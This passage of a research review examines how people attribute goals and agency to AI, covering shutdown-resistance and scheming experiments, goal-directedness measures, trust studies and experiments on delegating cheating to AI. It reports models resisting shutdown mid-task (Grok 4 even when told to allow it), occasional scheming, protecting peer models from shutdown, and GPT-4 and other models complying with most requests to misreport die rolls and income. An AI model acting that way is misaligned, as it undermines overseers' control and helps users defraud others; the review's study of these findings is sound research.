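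An unfinished task cannot explain this result, but something other than a survival drive might. To count as self-preserving, a model had to argue for whichever system it was playing, even one that nobody had installed yet. A lawyer who argued for whichever client had hired her would show the same pattern without caring about either client. Migliarini and colleagues define the "self" as the model's role in a given context, and their measure can show that a model's choices depend on that role, but not why.

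Reasoning before answering also reduced the inconsistency. In one pair of related Qwen models, the rate was 76.6% for the version without extended reasoning and 33.2% for the version with it. This suggests that some of the bias comes from hasty advocacy, although other differences in how the two versions were trained may also have affected the rate.

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave AI agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals in four realistic settings. They found almost no scheming, which they defined as secretly pursuing such aims. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed at a rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts the researchers designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but wording taken from real products rarely did. An operator's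 description of the job can therefore help create the goal-directed behaviour that an observer later attributes to the model itself.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), models protected another AI model from shutdown although nobody had told them to, and their motive is also in dispute. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why they did it (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Candidate explanations include role-playing and an overgeneralised idea of harm. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), found that models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI peer. This counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems but does not identify the motive.

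### Measuring goal-directedness

The shutdown experiments test which goal a model pursues. Researchers can also study how strongly it pursues a goal they have given it. Success at the task is a poor measure of this, because a model may fail through lack of ability rather than lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow.

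Their formula can be written with three average scores:

**Goal-directedness = (A − R) / (F − R)**

A is the model's actual score, R is the score from choosing at random, and F is the score the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. A result of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative result means it does worse than chance, and a result above 1 suggests that the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

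To find F, the researchers split a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has some random error, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and they record its errors. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated just as well while building and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

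Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best possible tower is 17. A model that estimates heights well as a separate task might be able to average 16.8 centimetres. If its towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A second model that estimates heights less well might be able to average only 16.2. If it does, it scores 1, although its towers are the same average height as the first model's.

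Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

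The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model. The order was also broadly similar in a separate test of whether models would rebuild a fallen tower. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

The method assumes that a model understands how the parts of the task fit together; otherwise, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. It also assumes that the model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the full task; otherwise, F will be too low. The researchers excluded models with extended reasoning because these often invented responses from the environment, so the results provide little evidence about the reasoning models in the shutdown dispute.

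The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that takes few measurements may be pursuing another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short. For the same reason, the score cannot detect a survival drive, but it could help test Palisade's explanation. If models resist shutdown to finish their tasks, those that score high on goal-directedness should tend to resist more when a shutdown would interrupt them, provided that their instructions don't make clear whether the task or the shutdown takes priority.

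### Changing the maze and looking inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, and examined its internal states. The model had to move one square at a time across a grid to a marked goal. It could see the whole grid, so it did not have to explore or remember anything.

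The researchers first checked whether the model's success depended on accidental features of the layout. They mirrored and rotated the grids, swapped rows with columns and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that merely tended to move towards one corner would have done worse on some of the altered grids. The model's share of optimal moves fell from about 97% on grids seven squares wide to 79% on grids fifteen squares wide.

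The team also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs where the model picked up the useless key might conclude that it wanted the key, although it usually headed straight for the goal.

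The researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read specific information from the numbers inside a model. One probe identified the type of each square, such as wall or open space, with about 70% to 75% accuracy. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls poorly. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for random guessing. Predictions of longer plans were much less accurate, though still better than chance.

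The reconstructed maps can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal. If the model's internal map places the goal too far left, a step left may be wrong on the real grid but sensible on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many of the failures may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

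This figure needs some caution because there are only four possible moves, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices also matched the real grid more often than the reconstructed one. And the model may not use the information that a probe can read. When the researchers tested this by altering the internal states, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

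Applying the method to shutdown would be harder. In the grid experiment, the researchers knew where the goal was and could train a probe on thousands of correct examples. Nobody has a comparable set of models known to have a survival drive, so a probe for one would have no reliable training examples.

### Is there a fact about what a model wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a particular description fits a system, and another description may fit it equally well. They give several reasons:

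- **A goal can be more or less specific.** A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply food. It may want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. Its run fits all of these.
- **Different mechanisms can produce the same goal.** Two systems may both seek cheese while working in quite different ways inside, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other.
- **A goal may depend on the outside world.** A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.
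- **Agents affect one another.** Two mice competing for the same cheese have to anticipate each other's choices, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

The shutdown dispute illustrates the problem of specificity. In Palisade's original test, "it wants to stay on" and "it wants to stay on until it has finished" predicted the same behaviour. The DeepMind team tested them separately by moving the shutdown to the end of the task, where only the first description predicted resistance. The three models did not resist in any of 2,000 runs. An attribution can therefore fail a test even if no test can single out one correct description.

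Such a test leaves some ambiguity, because "finish the maths problems", "submit the answers" and "do well in what looks like a puzzle" all fit much of Gemini's behaviour. Further experiments could separate these goals, but finer distinctions would always be possible. A supervisor needs to settle only the distinctions that change what she should do. She needs to know whether a model will obey a stop command, but may not need to know whether it is trying to finish the problems or submit the answers.

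Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals inside artificial networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether a probe could identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This result is evidence against a universal goal detector that works across separately trained systems, but it is weaker evidence against the grid-world probes, which used the changing internal states of a single model on a task the researchers had already defined.

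Their point about the outside world applies more directly to both measurement studies. Everitt and colleagues chose the tower as the goal, and Arghal and colleagues chose a square on the grid. Neither method can identify an unknown goal without the researcher's description of the task. A test that scored only progress towards the official goal would record a detour to the useless key as an error, without explaining why the model made it.

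Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could, in theory, avoid some of the odd results of earlier definitions, such as treating a stone that cannot move as if it were seeking cheese. They are also open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and do not apply the measures too widely. They propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations under changing conditions. The shutdown experiments did this on a small scale and were most informative when the researchers changed one condition at a time.

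### "It wants to live" and "it is trying to finish"

An attribution is too broad when it predicts behaviour in situations where that behaviour does not occur. "It wants to live" suggests that a model will resist shutdown even after finishing its work, and will resist more strongly when a newer model is about to replace it permanently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did neither. The phrase also suggests fear or an attachment to life, which none of these experiments measured.

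The explanation "It is trying to finish" is about right for the original test, because the models resisted shutdown during the task and stopped resisting once they had submitted their answers. However, a clear instruction could override the effort to finish. The explanation "It misunderstood the instructions" is too narrow for Grok 4, which often kept working after the user had explicitly told it to allow a shutdown.

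How operators explain a model's avoidance of shutdown affects what they would do next. Someone who believes the model wants to live might promise to restart it later, which wouldn't change the behavior of a model that is trying to meet a deadline. Someone who thinks the model is trying to finish a task would state what takes priority, let the model save its work where that is safe, and expect more trouble in the middle of long jobs. Someone who thinks the model only misunderstood its instructions might rewrite the prompt and leave the model with access to its own off switch. Grok 4's results are a good reason to remove that access as well.

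## Taking advice from ChatGPT

Few people have to shut down a language model, but many more have to decide whether to believe its answers. If seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people rely on it, those who see one should be more likely to believe it when it contradicts them.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) looked for this effect in 410 American adults in July and August 2024. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed "ChatGPT's choice", and the participant could change their answer or keep it.

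The advice presented as ChatGPT's came from ten people who had done the quiz earlier. Each participant saw one person's answers, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was and how it looked. Separately, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on whether it has conscious experiences and on its capacity for 20 mental states. Ten of these states, including fear, guilt and pleasure, made up "experience", and the other ten made up "intelligence". About half of the participants gave their ratings before the quiz and half gave them afterwards.

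The intelligence group mixes agency, such as planning and deciding, with ability, such as memory and knowledge. None of the items were about whether ChatGPT has goals or intentions.

### Intelligence, experience and consciousness

On average, participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 and its experience at 12. They disagreed with its advice on 39% of the questions and switched to its answer in 58% of those cases. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points on the scale. People who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues did not test the reasons for these patterns, but they suggest that users treat knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy and may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

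About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, while the other 57% allowed at least some possibility that it is conscious. Participants who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often (−0.10).

The figure of −0.10 is barely significant by the usual statistical test. That test is less reliable here because the researchers had planned for 200 participants, found the results inconclusive and recruited more. They therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. The data were about fifty times as likely if consciousness ratings were unrelated to advice-taking as they were if people who gave higher ratings took more advice. This is strong evidence, at least for a quiz, against the common worry that people who believe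 a chatbot is conscious will defer to it.

The evidence does not settle whether the true correlation is zero or slightly negative, because the data were only about twice as likely under no correlation as under a correlation in either direction. People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to credit it with more experience and, to a lesser degree, more intelligence. These two groups of mental states had opposite relations to advice-taking, which may have cancelled each other out.

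People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general. From those answers alone, a researcher might have wrongly predicted that they would also rely more on its advice. People who said they trusted the advice on this quiz did follow it more (0.58), but the trust questions did not capture how attributions of consciousness relate to behaviour.

Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious than other participants did, and they took its advice less often. How often participants used ChatGPT and similar chatbots was not clearly related to how conscious they rated ChatGPT or how often they took its advice.

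### Advice no better than their own

The advice was right 62.5% of the time. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time and their final answers 63.1%, so the advice did not measurably help. Each question had only two possible answers, so when a participant and an adviser disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Since participants and advisers were about equally accurate, the advice was right in about half of these disagreements, and switching to it was no more likely to produce a right answer than keeping the first one.

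How much intelligence or experience people attributed to ChatGPT was also unrelated to the accuracy of the advice they had received (correlations of 0.05 and 0.03). This held even among those who rated ChatGPT after the quiz. Participants who received better advice did not follow it more often, and the rate of switching did not fall during the quiz (57% in the first half, 60% in the second).

Attributions therefore did not help people tell good advice from bad, although they correlated with how much advice people took. This result fits the idea that people rely on a system based on their impression of it rather than its track record. It does not show that people ignore evidence of mistakes, because participants had little chance to notice any. The quiz apparently never told them which answers were correct, and most of the advice agreed with what they already thought.

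The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better on country populations. Participants who credited it with a good memory for facts may well have been right about ChatGPT but misjudged how much to rely on the advice they were shown. A similar error can occur without deception when people ask a usually reliable system a question it handles badly.

The study is also correlational, so it cannot show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent caused people to take its advice. Some people may trust technology of any kind more readily than others, and so be more likely both to rate ChatGPT highly and to follow its advice. People who knew little geography may have switched answers more often and also been more impressed by anything that offered an answer. Following the advice might also have raised people's opinion of ChatGPT, although average ratings were about the same whether people gave them before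 or after the quiz.

The sample may also have leaned towards people who took the advice seriously. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 participants who often could not remember what ChatGPT had just chosen. This was a reasonable attention check, but it may have removed some people who had decided to ignore the advice.

### Robots that can plan or feel pain

Testing whether an attribution changes behaviour requires changing the attribution and keeping everything else the same. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with two games played for money. In the trust game, sending money pays off only if the partner returns enough of it. In the dictator game, the partner has no decision to make, so any money the player sends is a gift, and the researchers used it to measure altruism.

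In a first experiment in 2021, 730 Americans played a trust game and a dictator game with six robots, whose pictures ranged from very machine-like to very human-like. Robots that people rated higher in agency received more money in the trust game, and those rated higher in experience received more in the dictator game. One almost-human face looked eerie to most people. They rated it higher in experience but slightly lower in agency than the next most machine-like face, and sent it less money in the trust game.

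Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in gifts and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in trust, but these figures were calculated from the averages for only six pictures. The pictures also differed in other ways, and the robots that seemed to have more agency were generally more pleasant to look at.

Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in March 2024 with 150 new participants, varying only a written description. Players read that the robot was or was not "capable of planning actions and exercising self-control" and, separately, that it was or was not capable of feeling pain. In the trust game, they sent more to robots described as capable of planning and self-control, whether or not the robots were also described as capable of feeling pain. In the dictator game, they gave more to robots described as capable of feeling pain, regardless of how the robots'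 agency was described. The pictures no longer made a detectable difference.

This is causal evidence that a cue can change a decision about money, and it agrees with the ChatGPT quiz, where higher ratings of intelligence went with more reliance and higher ratings of experience did not. But it cannot separate agency from competence. A robot that is "not capable" of planning or self-control sounds defective, and few people would entrust money to a defective partner, whatever they thought about its goals. Describing the robot as having self-control may also have hinted at good character, because it suggests that the robot could resist keeping all the money.

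Neither game involved a conversation with a language model, and nobody had to supervise the robot afterwards. A designer could use the result to make a system seem more trustworthy without making it more reliable, by describing it as an agent. The paper recommends giving robots a sense of agency to build trust, for instance in banking and career advice.

### A car called Iris

Ten years earlier, in *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) had tried to separate what a machine does from how human it seems. They randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had an autonomous car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same autonomous car, but it was called Iris and its recorded female voice gave the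 explanations.

Participants drove one course, filled in a questionnaire and then drove a second course, on which a vehicle pulled out and hit them. The crash was practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. The researchers measured the change in each participant's heart rate and asked 42 students to judge from video how startled the participant looked. They treated calmness as a behavioural sign of trust.

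| Average score | Ordinary car | Autonomous car | Autonomous car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind, from 0 to 10 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness after the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away from the simulator | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

On the trust, calmness and blame scales, zero is roughly the average across all participants. Autonomy alone raised people's reported trust in the car but did not make them calmer in the crash. Adding the name and voice made them calmer, but the further rise in reported trust was not statistically significant. The main finding, that people trusted Iris more, comes from combining the two kinds of measure.

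People blamed the autonomous car more than the ordinary one, but they blamed Iris, the autonomous car with a name, less than the unnamed one. Waytz and colleagues had expected people to blame Iris less because they would think the car competent and see that the other driver was at fault. If Iris had avoided the crash, the researchers would have expected people to give it more credit.

The last row of the table, looking away from the road, is probably the most relevant to oversight because it is a real lapse in supervision. People looked away equally rarely in both autonomous cars, so rarely that the experiment could hardly have found a difference. A slower heartbeat after a crash, by contrast, could mean trust, but it could also mean that a friendly voice is soothing. Heart rate and visible startle were only weakly correlated (0.28).

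The study also measured a humanlike mind mostly by competence. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. General Motors, which had an interest in learning how to make drivers comfortable with autonomous cars, paid for part of the research, though that is no reason to dismiss it. The tests of humanlike chatbots in several countries showed that a name and a warm manner do not reliably raise trust in today's systems.

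### Can software betray anyone?

All these findings fit a simple story in which people trust a machine more when it seems more capable of thinking and acting. Vanneste and Puranam (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, argue that the same perception can also reduce trust. Theirs is a theory and not an experiment, and it describes three effects of seeing more agency in an AI system:

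- **The system seems more capable.** This makes it seem more trustworthy, as the simple story predicts.
- **The system's own character matters more, and its designer's matters less.** Someone who sees a chatbot as a mere instrument has to ask whether the company behind it is trustworthy. Someone who sees it as an agent asks whether the chatbot is.
- **A failure would hurt more.** People dislike being betrayed, over and above whatever they lose by it, and only something that could have chosen otherwise can betray them.

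The total effect depends on which of these is largest. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a summary of the theory for general readers, uses a puppet to explain the effect on designers: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." Apparent agency could therefore help a company that users distrust and harm one they trust, because in both cases people would pay less attention to the company.

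Research outside AI supports the idea that people will accept a worse option to avoid betrayal. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two airbags. Drivers in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying with the first airbag and a 1% chance with the second, plus a 0.01% chance that the second airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only about a third of participants chose the second airbag, even though it nearly halves the risk of death. If this choice reflects a sense of betrayal, people might well feel betrayed by algorithms too.

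Kormylo's own experiment suggests that they don't. He had 275 people invest in a simulated market over 40 rounds, and in each round they could make their own decision or leave it to an adviser. For some, the adviser was a business student called Brandon, whom they met on a video call, and for the others it was an algorithm. Both advisers used the same formula, and participants knew that people who took the advice had earned more on average.

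After ten rounds, one group learned that the adviser would occasionally invest too much on purpose. Another learned that it would occasionally do so by accident, and a third received no warning. The expected earnings from taking the advice were the same in every case, so a participant who cared only about money had no reason to react differently to a betrayal than to a mistake. The share of rounds in which people used the adviser was as follows:

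| Adviser | No warning | Warning of accidental errors | Warning of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Algorithm | 41% | 49% | 46% |

People relied less on a human adviser when warned that the adviser might betray them, but not when warned that the adviser might make mistakes. Neither warning reduced overall use of the algorithm. People may have reacted to the algorithm's possible betrayal in the first few rounds, but the reaction faded. A repeat of the study with Virginia Tech students found a similar but statistically weaker drop for a human adviser. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the published version of the study, also reports no betrayal aversion towards algorithms.

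Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, found something similar with the trust game. Participants faced either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did, so the chance of a poor return was the same. Participants trusted the machine more, and software that reads facial expressions detected more anger in those deciding whether to trust a person.

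These results fit Vanneste and Puranam's theory quite well, though they may seem to contradict it. Kormylo's algorithm appeared on screen as a graphic of a program at work, with no name and no conversation. If people saw little agency in it, the theory predicts that they would not feel betrayed by it. A real test of the theory would vary how much agency the same algorithm appears to have, then warn people that it might act against them. Neither experiment did this, so we can't tell from them whether a talkative assistant with a name would bring betrayal aversion back.

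In the trust game that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, the rules gave every player a reason to fear betrayal, yet people sent no less to the humanlike versions than to the plain one. This weakly suggests that the fear does not grow with human-likeness, but the study did not measure perceived agency.

### When seeing an agent raises trust

Distinguishing two kinds of trust resolves part of the disagreement. In a review of the research, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate performance trust, which is confidence that a system works well, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people judge the system as if it had a character, not that it really has one.

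The population quiz required almost entirely performance trust, or trust in ChatGPT's ability to answer correctly. ChatGPT had nothing to gain by naming the wrong country, so participants who saw it as able to reason and decide had little reason to worry about its motives. The same is largely true of a self-driving car. In such cases, people probably treat agency mainly as a sign of competence, so those who attribute more agency to an AI should trust it more.

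Vanneste and Puranam's warning applies better where a system or its maker could gain at the user's expense. An assistant may be very good at finding hotels and still favour those that pay commission. A user who sees the assistant as a tool will put a bad recommendation down to a fault in the product or a trick by the company, but if she sees it as an agent that knows what she wants, she may feel it has been disloyal. She could then become more suspicious the more intelligent it seems, because a clever adviser is better at hiding what it is doing.

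Some evidence suggests that discovering hidden motives lowers trust in language models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics in the advice of an AI agent with a hidden incentive. People who saw these warnings rated the agent's intentions 0.84 standard deviations lower, and also thought it less ethical and less reliable. Their intention to rely on its advice fell less, by 0.52 standard deviations. Some of the differences remained after all participants had learned of the hidden incentive.

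Here people came to see an agent as having bad aims, which is different from coming to see something as an agent. The warnings also made it seem less reliable, so people may have intended to rely on it less for that reason rather than because of its aims. The study also measured only participants' stated intentions. Still, the result fits the prediction that what people think an AI wants will matter most when its interests conflict with theirs.

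Other studies also show a gap between people's opinions of AI and their actions. Everett and colleagues cite people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and others who use one they say they do not trust. In a cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. Someone who says a chatbot might be manipulating her may therefore keep taking its advice.

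One weakness of the trust game as a measure of behaviour is that, as Everett and colleagues point out, an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do. Someone who sends it 50 points may be guessing how the experimenters programmed it, which is closer to trusting a designer than trusting an agent. The population quiz avoids this problem because people really do take advice from chatbots, but it included no conflict of interest.

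Which judgement matters also depends on context. Everett and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 AI systems in which perceived performance predicted overall trust better than perceived morality did for the AI behind Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. People might similarly shift from judging an assistant's performance to judging its morality when it goes from giving directions to recommending investments, although the underlying model is the same. The population quiz is therefore a poor guide to whether people will let an AI agent act for them at work, where mistakes and conflicting aims can both do damage.

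Users also have their own aims, and Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to call an AI's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. A customer may be happy with an adviser that bends the rules in her favour, even if she would fear one that bent them against her.

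## Cheating through a machine: experiments on delegation

People who would not break a rule themselves sometimes let someone else do it. A manager who demands higher sales and asks no questions about methods can profit from his staff's lies without lying himself. People who see an AI system as an agent might use it the same way, giving it a goal and letting it do the dishonest part.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheat more when they can do it through a machine, and that the increase depends heavily on how they give their instructions. The experiments varied the form of the instructions but did not measure whether participants saw the machine as an agent. They are therefore good evidence about delegation but only indirect evidence about agency attribution.

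### Ten rolls of a die

In the first study, 597 Americans each watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Cheating at this task is minor, but it predicts other misconduct, such as travelling without a ticket.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way:

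| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll in person | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each side of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

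In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people set out to cheat. Only the "accuracy" end of the dial counted as honest, so someone who picked one of its seven positions at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who chose the middle as a reasonable compromise counted as a partial cheat. With explicit rules, a person had to state a false number to count as a cheat. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers reported, but careless or middling dial settings would have raised those numbers too.

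### Testing the moral-distance explanation

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people pass up profitable lies partly because they want to see themselves as honest. Explicit rules make that hard for people who cheat, because they have to write down that a one should be reported as a six. With the dial, they only have to set it toward profit, and the program determines which numbers to change. This gap between a person and the wrong done on their behalf is often called moral distance.

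Honesty fell as the instructions became less specific, which fits this explanation well. But honesty was also 20 percentage points lower with explicit rules than without delegation, which fits less well because the rules left nothing vague. The researchers had not expected this difference. Acting through a program may create some distance however clear the instructions are. Or it may be easier to fill in one set of rules than to look at ten rolls in turn and lie about them.

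About half of people delegated regardless of which method they were offered, although the researchers had also predicted that more would do so with training data or the dial. If people were delegating to find cover for cheating, more of them should have delegated when offered the dial. It seems more likely that the dial encouraged cheating among people already using it.

Participants also reported how guilty and how responsible they felt, but their answers showed no clear pattern. This is only weak evidence against moral distance, because people who cheated through the dial may have felt less guilt for each lie but had more lies to feel guilty about.

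Even if moral distance explains the cheating, participants may not have seen the program as an agent. One might have thought that the program chose to lie, while another might just have preferred not to spell out the lie, much as someone might sign a tax return without reading it closely. Both could feel better about setting the dial to "maximize profit" than about typing in ten sixes.

The program behind the dial could hardly be blamed for the cheating. It picked one of the ten rolls at random, raised or lowered it, and repeated this until the total matched the participant's setting. Anyone who believed the program had decided to cheat was attributing the participant's choice to it. A direct test of agency attribution would keep the dial but vary how much the program seems to decide for itself, then check whether people cheat more when it seems to decide more.

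### Asking a person or a chatbot to cheat

The third study came closer to such a test. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a chatbot. People presumably see far more agency in a human. If participants found it easier to delegate a lie to something that can make its own choices, we would expect them to have asked the human to cheat more often than the chatbot.

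Participants reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no detectable difference between instructions for humans and for machines. This counts against a large effect of perceived agency, but a smaller one could still exist. A human can think badly of someone who asks for a lie, so embarrassment may have cancelled out any advantage of leaving the choice to someone else.

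A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference is small but statistically reliable. If people preferred to pass their lies to an agent, we would expect them to want the human to declare less than the machine.

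Instructions in ordinary language can be at least as vague as those given with a dial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant wrote as if the machine could take a hint and weigh it against its conscience, though the message ended with a smiley and may have been a joke.

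Only 25% of participants seem to have used this freedom to cheat, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rates with training data or the dial. However, independent raters thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have understated what they wanted, or the raters may have read hints into innocent instructions. Vagueness alone does not seem to produce as much cheating as the dial, which also offered profit as a ready-made goal.

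In a further experiment, participants could choose a human or machine to report for them after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest reporters, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This suggests they were willing to use evidence of a machine's behavior when it suited them. But it does not show that they thought the machine had intentions, since a tool that reliably inflates numbers is just as profitable as one that intends to cheat.

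### How often people and machines obeyed

Köbis and colleagues then gave the die-roll instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The people earned five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. People and GPT-4 both nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the writer wanted a six every time, people fully complied with about 40% of the requests, while GPT-4 complied with about 95%.

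Other models showed the same pattern. In a test of four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The pattern also did not depend on people writing blunter instructions for machines. When the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, without telling the recipients, many people still refused and the machine still complied.

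The tax study's results were slightly different. When the writer wanted to declare no income, the models were as likely as people to reject the request outright, but much less likely to compromise. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases. People declared part of the income in 39% of cases and none in 26%, while the models declared part in 4% and none in 61%.

These results also help judge whether an attribution of agency is calibrated. When someone asks a model for as much money as possible and later says that it chose to lie, the lie usually follows from her own request. The excuse is more plausible when the request is ambiguous, because the model then has to determine how far to go. Both people and machines behaved less predictably when the person writing the instructions wanted only partial cheating.

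The researchers tried to prevent the cheating with extra instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. General reminders about honesty were less effective, as was the same ban in the system prompt. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, models likewise obeyed an instruction more often when it came in the user's message. But a user who wants a false report has no reason to add such a ban, so it is of limited use against deliberate cheating. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may comply at different rates.

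Delegation can increase dishonesty even if nobody attributes more agency to machines or asks them to cheat more often, because models more often carry out in full requests that many people would refuse or soften.

### Leaving a donation to an AI

Two experiments in the Karlsruhe dissertation, which Hüholt wrote up with the economist Nora Szech, tested whether people are more willing to leave a moral decision to an AI or to another person. The second also measured perceived responsibility and perceived agency. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, a choice that involved no cheating. The researchers paid out one in ten of the donations. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to either an AI or another participant, depending on random assignment. Those who did would not learn the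 outcome.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a human. In the second, with 4,843 people in the United States and Germany, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Many earlier studies had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Hüholt suggests that this changes when people can use a machine to avoid making an uncomfortable decision themselves.

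The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Both options therefore relied on the judgement of people much like the participant, but participants did not know this.

Participants in the second experiment also rated their responsibility on a five-point scale, combining how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how much moral duty they felt:

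| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

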